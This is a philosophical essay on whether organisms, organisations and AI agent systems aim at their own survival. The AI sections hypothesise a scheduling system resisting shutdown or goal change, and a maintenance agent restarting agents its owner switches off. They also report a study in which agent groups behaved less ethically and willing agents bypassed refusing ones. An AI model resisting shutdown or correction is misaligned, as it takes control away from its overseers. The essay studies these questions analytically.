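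If milk glands have a function, then some functions don't help maintain the individual. Mossio and Bich say that the evolutionary account in effect treats the whole lineage as the system and its continuation as the goal, which would make an animal's survival a means to that goal. They reply that selection can only act on organisms that already survive and reproduce, so an organism's ability to maintain itself is more fundamental than selection. This is a good reason to study how individuals maintain themselves, but it doesn't show that milk glands lack a function or that their function is to maintain the mother.

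One could accept both accounts, since the organisational account explains how a part helps this animal maintain itself, and the evolutionary account explains why animals of this kind have the part. The argument for a top goal can then use "function" only in the organisational sense. But in that sense functions contribute to self-maintenance by definition, so the claim that they do gives us no information about milk glands or the other things that animals do.

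### Whether self-maintenance is a goal at all

If a system had a goal whenever it helped maintain the conditions for its own existence, candle flames and hurricanes would have goals. A candle flame melts the wax, draws in fresh air and keeps itself hot enough to burn. A hurricane draws in the warm, moist air that drives it.

Mossio and Bich leave open whether a flame or a hurricane constrains itself in the relevant sense, and report that researchers disagree about it. On their account, though, neither has closure, which only a more complex system could have.

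Closure of constraints distinguishes a bacterium from a flame, but it doesn't explain why the bacterium's way of lasting should be a goal. Bedau's example of the pendulum with a distant waterfall showed that complexity alone does not produce goals. Suppose that, whatever happens, the ribosome in the imaginary cell assembles enzymes at a fixed rate and the enzyme makes fats at a fixed rate. If something tears the membrane, neither will speed up to repair it, and the cell may leak until it dies even though its constraints were closed.

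The case for attributing a goal to the cell would be much stronger if a torn membrane made the enzyme work faster. The cell would then meet both Di Paolo's requirement and the regulation criterion. The second premise is plausible for real organisms because they constantly counteract threats to their existence in this way, not just because their parts depend on one another.

In *There is only one goal or drive*, the writer Jamie Freestone argues more simply that nothing can pursue any goal unless it lasts long enough to do so. He concludes that self-perpetuation is the final goal of living things and perhaps their only one. He concedes that it is tautological to say that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, and he thinks all goals are, strictly speaking, somewhat illusory.

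Even setting aside his doubts about goals in general, the conclusion doesn't follow. People can't play chess without a board, but preserving the board isn't the aim of the game. Nobody could pursue any goal if the sun went out, but hardly anyone has the goal of keeping it burning.

Freestone himself mentions predators that eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, and parasites so virulent that they die out with their hosts. A reader of his essay pointed out that many people want sex but not children. Evolution may explain why they want sex, but that doesn't make reproduction their goal. Similarly, a creature may want food because food kept its ancestors alive, without wanting anything further.

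Mossio and Bich's argument is better than Freestone's because they appeal to what an organism does to secure the conditions it needs, not just to its need for them. A snowman also needs cold to continue existing, but it does nothing to stay cold.

### Reproduction and self-sacrifice

In most octopus species, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs, and she dies around the time they hatch. Some *E. coli* bacteria burst and release a poison that kills competing strains, which can leave more food for their relatives. These organisms do not seem to maintain themselves, so either they have goals that don't serve self-maintenance, or self-maintenance serves a further goal.

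A defender of the argument might say that we have drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place. When a honeybee dies defending its hive, perhaps the colony is the system that maintains itself, and the bee is one of its parts. Mossio and Bich allow that symbioses and ecosystems might be closed too. Similarly, one could count the octopus mother and her young as a single continuing system, but then the mother's own survival is no longer the top goal, and the view comes close to the evolutionary one it was meant to replace.

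Moreover, if we may enlarge the system whenever an organism sacrifices itself, no sacrifice could count against the claim that systems aim to maintain themselves. We need a reason for drawing the boundary that doesn't depend on that claim. Montévil and Mossio propose calling a set of mutually dependent constraints closed only if it is the largest such set, given what biologists know at the time. This stops us from treating an arbitrary part of an organism as a system in its own right.

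Organisms also depend on one another, which creates a difficulty. In Freestone's example, the Hawaiian bobtail squid feeds sugar to luminous bacteria inside its body, and their light hides its silhouette from predators below. If the squid and the bacteria form one closed set, neither seems to be closed by itself. Montévil and Mossio recognise that their account would be seriously weakened if individual organisms usually failed to count as closed. Their requirement of direct dependence excludes some looser partnerships, such as a group in which some people hunt and others cook, because the hunters' catch has to go through further processes before it maintains anybody. They also think one can draw boundaries between the partners in a symbiosis.

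If both the squid and the pair are closed, each could have its own self-maintenance as its top goal. The squid's survival would help maintain the pair, but that would be a further goal of the pair, not of the squid. The octopus is harder to explain this way, because she gives up her own survival and the only obvious larger system is her lineage.

Barandiaran and Rama offer another way to understand self-sacrifice, because their account of behaviour concerns a different kind of self-maintenance. On this account, an agent's identity is a web of habits and skills that maintains itself. Repeating a habit strengthens it, which makes further repetition more likely. They compare a single habit to a parasite, and think that an identity arises only when many habits depend on one another. A hunger striker might therefore be maintaining her identity even as she starves.

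Self-maintenance fits some human sacrifices better if the self is an identity made up of habits rather than a body. But if a hunger striker dies, her habits die with her, so it is odd to say that she died to keep them going. We could instead say that she died for what her identity stands for, but then her goal is to be true to something, not to continue. If we count whatever a person is willing to die for as her identity, self-maintenance becomes her top goal by definition.

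### Goals without a central controller

Barandiaran and Rama also explain how an agent's smaller goals might serve self-maintenance. They put self-maintenance at the top of a hierarchy in which each goal is a means to the one above it, down to the movements of particular muscles. For example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in her favourite glass, which reminds her of the past and puts her at ease. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she could get the drink from the refrigerator, a shop or a café, so when the shop has none she tries the café. If she could not get it anywhere, she would need another way to feel at ease.

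On a demanding account of goal-directed behaviour, an agent must begin to act because of the goal and be able to adjust its behaviour on the way. If it succeeds, it must move on to something else, and if it fails, it must either try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal or turn to another goal. Getting a drink at a party meets these conditions much better than self-maintenance does. An organism never finishes maintaining itself, so it cannot move on to something else, and if it fails completely, it no longer exists to try again or turn to another goal.

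Hunger and injury do seem to be partial failures of self-maintenance, to which animals respond in all the required ways. But these responses show most directly that an animal has the goals of eating and avoiding injury. Whether it also has the goal of staying alive depends, as with the hospital, on whether something in it must register how close it is to dying.

Barandiaran and Rama say that no single node in the network of actions, such as walking to the refrigerator and reaching for a glass, corresponds to self-maintenance. They call it a category mistake to identify a goal with a node. But by the same reasoning, no node is the goal of getting a drink either, so the absence of a node for self-maintenance doesn't show that this goal, unlike the others, belongs only to the whole system. To show that, we have to examine the system's parts.

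*E. coli* is a good test case because biologists know many of its parts well. It digests glucose in preference to lactose, and it makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when it needs them. One protein responds to a signal that glucose is scarce, and another responds to a molecule that is usually present when lactose is. The two proteins let the cell read the genes for these enzymes at full speed only when both conditions hold. This helps keep the bacterium alive, but neither protein detects anything like a threat to the bacterium's life. A different set of proteins measures nutrients and toxins and steers the bacterium as it swims, and biologists know of no controller in charge of both sets.

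Bich and Bechtel (2026), in *Autonomy and Heterarchy*, argue that control in organisms is usually better described as a heterarchy than as a pyramid with one controller at the top. Their main example is glucose regulation in mammals. Cells in the pancreas release insulin when blood glucose is too high, and the nervous system can influence how much they release, but neither runs everything else in the body. Bechtel and Bich explain that most controllers are local and combine what they detect themselves with information from other controllers. Controllers can evolve to work together without a supervisor, because organisms whose controllers interfere badly with one another tend to die without offspring.

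Genes can benefit from survival without having it as their goal. Freestone remarks that in the long run it is the genes that perpetuate themselves, and the molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod thought of them as a program that directs the organism. But Maturana and Varela, as Mossio and Bich report, thought it arbitrary to single out the genes from all the other processes that make the organism a unity. Genes can't do anything without ribosomes to assemble proteins and a membrane to hold the cell together.

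So plausibly, no part of a bacterium has the goal of keeping it alive. We can't assume the same of people, since a person who wants to live presumably has something in her brain that encodes that desire. Whether only the whole organism has the goal of self-maintenance therefore depends on the organism.

Mossio and Moreno argue that a goal can belong only to the whole without the whole having some mysterious power over its parts. The parts maintain themselves collectively by acting on one another, and closure is a real feature of how they do it, even if the whole never acts on them. This partly answers DiFrisco and Gawne, who doubted that a whole system could regulate anything. A biologist who says that the bacterium keeps itself alive can still name the proteins responsible for each step.

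### What "top" can mean

Barandiaran and Rama draw an agent's goals as a simple hierarchy for clarity, but describe them as a heterarchy, in which no single element stands above all the others. Putting one goal at the top need not contradict this, because a goal can be at the top in different ways.

A goal might be top because it belongs to the part of the system that gives the orders, as a general's goal might be in an army. *E. coli* has no such part, so self-maintenance can't be its top goal in that sense. This is no objection to the argument, because its premise is that the goal belongs to no part.

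A goal might also be top because it prevails whenever it conflicts with another. Self-maintenance doesn't always prevail, since the octopus goes hungry to protect her eggs. There may be no goal that always does. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who introduced the idea of a heterarchy in 1945, described circular preferences. An animal might leave its food to hide, leave its hiding place to mate, and break off mating to eat. What it wants most would depend on which choice it faced, as with the trustees' preferences about the new wing.

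Finally, a goal might be top because it is the last answer when we keep asking what something is for. This is what "top" means in the argument, but in a system with closure the answers form a circle, so there is no last one. In the imaginary cell, the ribosome is for making the enzyme, the enzyme is for making the membrane, and the membrane is for keeping the ribosome's materials together. Self-maintenance answers a different question, which is what the whole circle achieves.

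Self-maintenance is the cell's top goal in this sense if it is a goal at all and the circle achieves nothing further for the cell. But this doesn't tell us how an organism would trade one thing off against another. For example, a female octopus stops eating when she has eggs, which no one would expect just from knowing that her organs all help to keep her alive.

### Survival as a means and survival as an end

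Self-preservation can be important to a system without being its top goal. Freestone describes an argument that goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. Suppose a very capable AI system has the sole goal of managing someone's schedule. It can't do this if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, so very different systems might all pursue self-preservation as an instrumental goal.

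Freestone thinks this is the wrong way round, and that a system will keep managing schedules only if doing so helps it to last. Under ordinary conditions, the two views predict much the same behaviour. The system will protect its power supply whether survival is its top goal or only a means of managing the schedule.

We can tell whether survival is a system's top goal or only a means to another goal by providing an equally good replacement, the test suggested for the hospital. Let p be the probability that the schedule goes well if the system survives, and q the probability if it doesn't. For a system whose only goal is the schedule, survival is worth p − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, survival raises the chance of success by 0.7, so the system has a strong reason to resist being switched off. If an equally good replacement is ready, q is also 0.9 and survival is worth nothing. A system with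 survival as its top goal would resist in either case.

Other changes should also reveal the difference, assuming that the system understands its situation:

| Situation | If survival is only a means to good scheduling | If survival is the top goal |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good replacement is ready | It lets its user switch it off | It resists |
| The user retires and has no more appointments | It stops protecting itself | It looks for another way to stay in use |
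| It can survive only by ruining the schedule for good | It keeps to the schedule and shuts down | It ruins the schedule |
| Its user wants to give it a different goal | It resists | It agrees if this helps it to survive |

No single row settles the matter. A system might value both survival and good scheduling for their own sake. It would resist a replacement but might still shut down to avoid ruining the schedule. Its resistance in the first case would show that survival isn't merely a means to good scheduling, but only the third case would show which goal prevails.

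We would also have to know what counts as surviving, as with a hospital that becomes a clinic after a merger. A system whose only goal concerns the schedule should accept an offer to copy it to another computer and erase the original. A system whose goal is its own survival might accept or refuse, depending on whether it aims to preserve its organisation or this particular copy.

Animals give mixed results on tests of this kind. An animal that lives alone in a zoo goes on eating and avoiding danger although it will never breed. This is some evidence that it values survival as more than a means to reproduction, though it may have no way of knowing that it will never breed. The octopus, by contrast, has her eggs in front of her, and food may be within reach. She may well have valued survival for its own sake until then, but once she has eggs to guard she no longer puts it first.

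## Whether organisations of people aim at their own survival

A charity usually has a document that states its purpose. Such statements make organisations useful for studying whether a system aims at its own survival, because some organisations outlast their stated purpose and others close once they have achieved it. But organisation theorists disagree about whether an organisation has any goals apart from those of the people in it.

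### Bargains, roles and policies

Richard Cyert and James March began *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) from the position that individuals have goals but collections of people do not. They treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things from it. The members bargain, and they offer one another money and promises about policy in return for cooperation. In a hospital, for example, the surgeons might get a scanner, the nurses shorter shifts, and the bank a reserve of sixty days' expenses. The organisation's objectives are the promises that result, and budgets and job descriptions keep them in force.

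The promises may conflict. Cyert and March thought that firms manage this by attending to different goals at different times, so the hospital might buy equipment until the reserve runs low and then save until the surgeons complain. Nothing in this process puts one objective above the rest. Survival would be an objective only if some member bargained for it, which may never happen, even though members can collect what they were promised only if the hospital stays open.

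In "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964), Simon argued that a decision has to satisfy many requirements at once, and that the goal is the whole set. One hospital kitchen might look for the cheapest menu with enough protein, and another for the most protein it can buy within its budget. They may well serve the same meals, although we would say the first aims at economy and the second at nutrition.

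Simon attaches these requirements to roles. Simonsen quotes his example of a park foreman, who must choose between cutting grass, planting and mending roads. The foreman judges these by standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that come from the law and from society, and his successor inherits them. We would therefore find the hospital's goals by listing the requirements attached to its jobs, especially the senior ones. These would include a sufficient reserve, filled posts and a sound roof. A hospital that meets all of these requirements will probably survive, even if survival is not one of them.

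The sociologist Charles Perrow (1961) distinguished an organisation's official goals, which appear in its charter and annual reports, from its operative goals, which we infer from its actual policies. He wrote about hospitals, and thought their operative goals depended on whether trustees, doctors or administrators were in control. Our hospital's official goal is to treat the sick of the district. If it turns away patients whose treatment would take the reserve below sixty days' expenses, then solvency is an operative goal and ranks above care. We can use Perrow's distinction to identify priorities that nobody would print in an annual report, but it doesn't give us a survival goal here, because the hospital has no policy on survival.

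### When a means becomes an end

Some sociologists think that organisations come to aim at their own survival even if they did not start with that goal. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels argued that this had happened to the German Social Democrats. The party had built up offices, newspapers, funds and a large paid staff, and a serious attempt at revolution would have put all of them at risk. Its leaders had created the organisation as a means to socialism but came to treat it as an end in itself.

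Robert Merton called this kind of change a displacement of goals in his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality". He was mainly interested in officials who follow rules for their own sake. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. Officials refused Balchen US citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years' continuous residence, although he had spent the time on an American ship and at an American base.

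Michels's party leaders protected their organisation, whereas Merton's immigration officials protected a rule, and an organisation whose staff cling to old rules may not survive. But in both cases the change begins with what individuals value. If a director who used to care about patients now cares only about keeping the hospital open, then survival is the director's goal. It may be the hospital's goal too, but then at least one member of the hospital shares it.

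Simon suggested in *Administrative Behavior* how to tell whether a director is loyal to an organisation's objectives or to the organisation itself. People loyal to the objectives resist changes to them, and may leave if the changes go too far. People loyal to the organisation will support any change of objectives that helps it survive and grow. A director who supported turning a struggling hospital into a profitable hotel, for example, would be showing the second kind of loyalty.

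### Beer's maxim and unwanted side effects

The British cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim was that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought a system's behaviour was a better starting point than anybody's good intentions. Meadows gave similar advice about governments that profess to care about the environment. If the maxim is literally true, staying open is one of the hospital's purposes, because it stays open year after year.

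In 2025 the writer Scott Alexander objected on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the maxim has absurd consequences. It implies that a cancer hospital's purpose is to cure about two-thirds of its patients, when its purpose is to cure as many as it can. It also implies that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, when their purpose is to carry passengers, and that the purpose of a defeated army was to lose.

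The cancer hospital and the army fall short of their aims because the task is hard or because someone opposes them. The buses serve their purpose but also emit carbon dioxide, which nobody wants. Our hospital's survival could likewise be a side effect of its offices' work.

Many readers told Alexander that he had missed the point of the maxim. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), the most popular alternative was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agreed that this was worth considering but still objected to the maxim. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten agreed that people misuse it, but suggested that a hospital may have no strong incentive to be better than average, regardless of its mission statement.

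The weaker version is reasonable, but it doesn't consider what would happen if the effect disappeared. If New York's buses stopped reaching their destinations, the city would change the routes or the drivers, but nobody would try to restore the buses' carbon dioxide emissions if those stopped. So an effect is good evidence of a system's purpose when the system acts to restore it after losing it, which is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents. Persistent failure is weaker evidence, because people may simply not know how to improve the system.

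### The March of Dimes after the vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to care for polio patients and find a way to defeat the disease. Its fund-raising campaign asked radio listeners to send their dimes to the White House. According to the foundation's own history, the comedian Eddie Cantor called the campaign the March of Dimes, which is now the foundation's name. By 1954, PBS reports, the foundation was receiving nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats to public health.

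The foundation also paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which researchers tested on more than 1.8 million children. In April 1955, the head of the trial announced that the vaccine was safe and effective, and vaccinations began within days (National Geographic, 2015). The foundation had achieved much of its purpose.

Two years later, the sociologist David Sills published *The Volunteers*, a book about the foundation's members. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes how the foundation faced the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects, a turning point that EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins* also records, but it kept its old methods. *Beverly Sills Leads Volunteers in March of Dimes Mothers March* describes a later campaign in which thousands of volunteers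 were still going from door to door.

David Sills called such a change a succession of goals. It differs from the displacement that Michels and Merton described, because the foundation had largely achieved its old goal before it adopted a new one. The case counts against the view that defeating polio was the foundation's top goal and its survival only a means to this. But people whom polio had already paralysed still needed care in 1958, so the work wasn't quite finished. The foundation's leaders may also have had a broader aim than its name suggested. If they wanted to protect children from disabling diseases, and had a national network of experienced volunteers, they might well have turned to birth defects next. A better test would be whether the foundation would have handed its volunteers to another charity that could have used them equally well.

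Other foundations have closed on purpose. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, set up the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and later decided that it should spend everything in his lifetime. It gave away about eight billion dollars, committed its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020. For years its staff worked towards a date when their jobs there would end. So survival is not the top goal of every organisation, even every rich and successful one. Closing was Feeney's goal, but it could also have been the foundation's, just as the hospital's clerk has the goal that came with her job.

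People commonly believe that the founders of America's great foundations wanted them to last forever. Wooster (1998) finds very little evidence of this. If he is right, some foundations may have become permanent without anyone intending it. An endowment that pays out no more than it earns will last until somebody decides to spend it. The survival of an endowed foundation, or of a richly endowed hospital, is therefore poor evidence of what it aims at.

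### How long public agencies last

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, examined the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die. He compared the US federal organisations of 1923 with those of 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that only 15 per cent of the earlier group had disappeared.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's sample was biased towards durable agencies. It left out every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, and it covered only executive departments, which may be safer than independent agencies. Lewis reports Kaufman's result as 27 terminations among 421 agencies, which would be 6 per cent. But 27 is 15 per cent of about 180, so the 421 presumably include agencies created after 1923.

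Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The government had terminated 251 of them by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but it is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Boin and colleagues later studied the 63 federal organisations that began during Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936.

| Study | Organisations | Followed until | Still in existence |
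|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Federal organisations that existed in 1923 | 1973 | 85% |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 1997 | 41% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 organisations created from 1933 to 1936 | 2007 | 25% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the periods differ and many of the agencies in Lewis's study were still young in 1997. But much of the contrast with Kaufman's result probably comes from short-lived agencies, because his sample left out any organisation that started and ended between his two dates. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work. More than half of the New Deal organisations lasted no longer than twelve years.

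The results also depend on what counts as the death of an agency. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all change, even if its staff carry on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board. Lewis notes that the government rarely gives up an activity once a law requires it. In such cases the purpose outlives the organisation, the reverse of what happened to Michels's socialists. Some agencies do outlive their purpose. Boin and colleagues mention the Federal Helium Reserve, which the government created in the 1920s to supply airships and kept until 1995.

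Even a planned closure may not happen on time. Eleven of the New Deal organisations had a sunset clause, which sets a date for closure unless legislators renew the organisation. They lasted an average of 21.6 years, counting the survivors' ages only up to 2007, while the others lasted 29.8. In Lewis's larger sample, though, temporary agencies faced about 3.7 times the risk of termination of similar permanent ones.

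Government agencies don't seem to outlast businesses. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, reviewed 33 studies and found the highest average death rates in the US federal government. Her comparison is rough because she divides the share of organisations that died by the number of years studied, which understates the yearly risk if many of them were founded late in that period.

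These studies refute the idea that agencies are immortal, but they don't show whether agencies aim to survive. An agency may try hard to survive and fail, and another may last because nobody wants to pay for closing it. Carpenter and Lewis found that politicians are *less* likely to terminate agencies when the deficit is high, which they attribute to the upfront costs of closing an agency, such as severance pay and relocation.

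### Selection among organisations

According to *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983), one of the main disputes in the field is whether organisations change by adapting or because their environment selects some forms over others. Selection can produce long-lived organisations even if none of them does anything to survive. If a thousand hospitals each have a 2 per cent chance of closing every year, about 200 of them will still be open after eighty years.

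It can also make organisations seem to get better at surviving. Suppose that half of the thousand hospitals have a 1 per cent chance of closing each year and the other half have a 5 per cent chance. In the first year, 3 per cent of them close. After forty years, about 335 of the safer hospitals and 64 of the riskier ones remain, and only 1.6 per cent of these close in the following year. The closure rate has fallen because most of the riskier hospitals have gone, although no individual hospital has become safer.

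Selection also does not have to favour organisations that do their work well. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that poor performance against targets did not make termination more likely. Ministers tended to terminate agencies that earlier ministers had created. In the United States, Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination rises by about two-thirds when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created.

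Boin and colleagues report that agencies last longer if their founders insulated them from political control, for example by giving their heads fixed terms. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, warns that if such agencies last longest, presidents may become unable to manage the executive branch. A president faced with many of these agencies might think they had all fought to escape control, when they had only kept the protections they started with.

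To distinguish selection from a survival goal, we need to see how a single organisation responds to a new threat. If selection is the whole explanation, the organisation will keep its old routines and survive only if they happen to suit the new situation. An organisation that aims to survive will change its routines, at least if it recognises the threat in time. Harter reports that Simon said in his lectures that organisations have a great advantage over organisms here, because they can consciously decide how to adapt.

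### Jobs and missions

An organisation may respond to threats because its staff are protecting their own interests. Clerks, surgeons and directors have salaries to protect, and they may fight a closure without caring about the organisation itself. The party officials Michels described had this motive too. Salaries can't explain why unpaid volunteers stayed with the March of Dimes, although they may have valued the companionship or standing it gave them.

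Offering all the staff equally good jobs elsewhere would test whether they resist closure only to protect their jobs. If they kept resisting, something else would be involved. Congress created a rough version of this test in 1995, when it abolished two scientific agencies in the Department of the Interior. More than 1,200 people lost their jobs at the Bureau of Mines, while most of the staff of the National Biological Service moved to the US Geological Survey. If staff resist closure to protect their jobs, the Bureau's staff should have fought harder than the Service's. The comparison would not be decisive, because the two agencies also differed in how much of their work would continue.

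People may also keep an organisation going for the sake of its mission. In 1950, Simon and his colleagues wrote that an agency looks for the power it needs "to carry on its program and survive", a phrase that Carpenter and Lewis quote. An agency that seeks support from legislators and interest groups may be doing so for either reason. We can tell which by using the replacement test from the case of the scheduling program. An agency that valued survival only for its mission would let itself close if another body could do the work equally well.

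### What the hospital would do

The tests for jobs and for the mission have to be combined. Suppose the hospital's staff care about their jobs and their patients, but not about the hospital. They would resist a closure that left the patients without care, even if they had new jobs. They would also resist a closure that cost them their jobs, even if another hospital took the patients. Either kind of resistance might look like a survival goal. Only an offer that provides for both staff and patients can show whether anything else is keeping the hospital open.

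| Situation | Fixed routines | Protecting jobs | Treating patients | Aiming to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new law will close hospitals without an emergency ward | Carries on as before | Opens a ward | Opens a ward | Opens a ward |
| The staff get equally good jobs, but the patients lose their care | Carries on as before | Accepts closure | Resists | Resists |
| Another hospital takes the patients, but the staff lose their jobs | Carries on as before | Resists | Accepts closure | Resists |
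| The staff get equally good jobs and the patients equally good care | Carries on as before | Accepts closure | Accepts closure | Resists |

The hospital we began with, whose three offices only follow their instructions, fits the column for fixed routines. No office is responsible for licences, so the hospital doesn't open an emergency ward in response to the new law. If the ministry offers the staff good jobs elsewhere, the personnel office advertises for replacements as people leave. It would be a mistake to conclude from this hiring alone that the hospital is trying to keep going after its staff and patients have stopped needing it, because it does nothing about the threat from the new law. Its eighty years of survival are better explained by routines that happened to suit the dangers it met, together with the closure of other hospitals whose routines did not. It can still count as aiming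 at survival by the basic regulation criterion.

Suppose a hospital's trustees open an emergency ward when the law changes, and later refuse to close the hospital even though the ministry has provided for all the staff and patients. This would be good evidence that the hospital aims to survive. But the trustees may be proud of the hospital and want it to last, in which case they share that goal.

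It is harder to find a case in which the hospital resists closure but no trustee values its survival for its own sake. One could arise if the trustees disagreed about what to do with its money. Suppose Ames wants to close the hospital and endow a school, Bell a library, and Cole a park. Each would rather keep the hospital open than pay for either of the other projects. Every proposal to close it then fails by two votes to one, and all three trustees vote for whatever keeps it open in the meantime, including the emergency ward. The hospital would pass every test in the table, although each trustee wants it open only to keep the money from the other two. Its resistance would end as soon as two of them agreed on a project.

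## Goals in systems made of AI agents

An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as running code or writing to other agents. When developers divide a job among several agents, it matters whether the group pursues anything that its members do not. Developers can often read every agent's instructions and messages, and run the group again with one thing changed. This gives them better evidence about the group's goals than we have about the goals of a hospital's trustees, whose reasons for keeping it open we usually have to guess.

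### Agents that consist of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, argued in 2024 that this subject needs a new mathematical theory. He told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that game theory describes interactions between agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries, but that no theory of similar quality describes interactions between a company and its own employees. Kulveit calls this subject "hierarchical agency", and it covers systems in which it is useful to take Dennett's intentional stance towards both the whole and its parts.

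He wants the theory to do three things:

- It should represent the whole and its parts by the same kind of mathematical object, so that a company can have parts and also be a part of something larger.
- It should describe influence in both directions, from the parts to the whole and from the whole to the parts.
- It should express what the whole wants of its parts, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal.

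Social choice theory, the study of voting and similar methods, describes how members' preferences lead to a group decision. But a decision is not an agent, and the theory doesn't easily cover how a group influences its members. Models of markets include influence in both directions, but Kulveit suspects they allow too few kinds of interaction.

Kulveit uses cults to show why comparing a group's preferences with its members' is not enough. Cult members approve of what the cult does, so the comparison shows no conflict, yet he thinks they have lost some of their own agency to the cult. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging makes the members better able to pursue their own aims. A good theory would distinguish the two cases.

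One reader of Kulveit's proposal asked if the key question was still whether the agents at the top of the hierarchy were aligned, which means roughly that they do what people intend. Kulveit answered that being on a higher level has nothing to do with being more powerful. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is on a higher level than its members because they are its parts, but it isn't a particularly strong agent. Conversely, an AI agent that gives orders to all the others in a group is still only one part of the group, so we can't tell from an agent's level which goal the others serve.

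The same reader asked whether Kulveit expected the first AI systems with general human-level abilities to consist of smaller agents. He replied that one could reasonably model them that way, as one can a human mind. The reader wasn't persuaded, and thought that modelling a mind as several agents is not very useful and appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. The reader expected that AI systems would likewise have components with different abilities and tendencies, but that these would not be much like agents.

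This is a good objection to treating every AI system as a hierarchy of agents. By Kulveit's own standard, a system whose components are not usefully modelled as agents falls outside the theory. But the objection doesn't apply to groups of AI agents, whose members can each plan and act alone.

A group can also lack a goal even when its members have goals. Another reader suggested that a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it better than every alternative. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Tossing a coin is the best choice for a player who wants to differ from an opponent who would otherwise guess her choice, so each player who tosses a coin may have a goal. But if both toss coins, the four possible pairs of heads and tails are equally likely. No preference among these pairs could make tossing coins better than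 picking one of them, so the two players together have no goal by this test.

### Aligned agents in a misaligned firm

Suppose AI agents do all the work of a small translation firm. One wins clients, several translate, one pays for the computing power they all run on, and one starts a new copy of any agent that fails. Their instructions cover only these tasks, and nobody has told any of them to preserve the firm.

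The owner has promised his clients confidentiality. One agent advertises the firm by publishing extracts from its translations, with the names removed but the dates left in. Another publishes a list of recent clients with the dates the firm worked for them. Either publication would be harmless alone, but anyone who compares the dates can tell which client sent which document. The firm has broken the owner's promise, although each agent did its task acceptably given what it knew.

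It would be a fallacy of composition to infer that the firm is aligned because its agents are aligned, and a fallacy of division to infer that one of its agents must be misaligned because the firm is misaligned. Retraining or replacing either agent would not solve the problem, which lies in how the owner divided the work. He would do better to have one agent check everything the firm publishes.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups of agents that used the same language model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a business proposal and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One of these tasks was to increase a regional bank's profits, and it was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had increased its own profits through discriminatory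 lending. The other two tasks were to write software, such as a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

On average, the groups did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Another language model graded the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from those that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups. Part of the difference came from refusals, which earned a perfect score for ethics. Single agents refused more often, whereas in a group the willing agents stopped writing to those that refused and finished the proposal without them. Among proposals that carried out the task, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a task about selling painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 and groups 3.42. People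 who rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which came from groups, also found a gap.

The experiment by Shen and colleagues shows that a model's good behaviour when working alone is poor evidence of how it will behave in a group. This may not hold for every model or task, as they acknowledge, and they chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics. The experiment doesn't quite show that well-behaved agents can make up a badly behaved group. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem did lose sight of the ethical limits on the whole, which resembles the case of the two publications. But aligned agents also failed to correct misaligned ones, so some agents in the groups were themselves behaving badly, although the same model behaved better alone.

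### Whether the firm aims to persist

Suppose the owner of the translation firm decides to close it and switches off its agents one by one, but the maintenance agent replaces each of them within minutes. The maintenance agent would do the same after a power cut, and may have no information that distinguishes the two cases, so the firm may only seem to be resisting closure. The owner can test this by telling the agent that he is closing the firm. If it then stops replacing the others, it was only following a routine before.

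The firm's response to a threat that no routine covers would be better evidence. Suppose its computing supplier says it will close the firm's account in a month. If the agents go on selling, translating and paying bills until the last day, the firm is not aiming to persist in any demanding sense. If they look for another supplier, the firm may be aiming to persist, but the agents might also be doing this for the clients. The owner could check this with the replacement test, by having another firm take over all the work and do it equally well.

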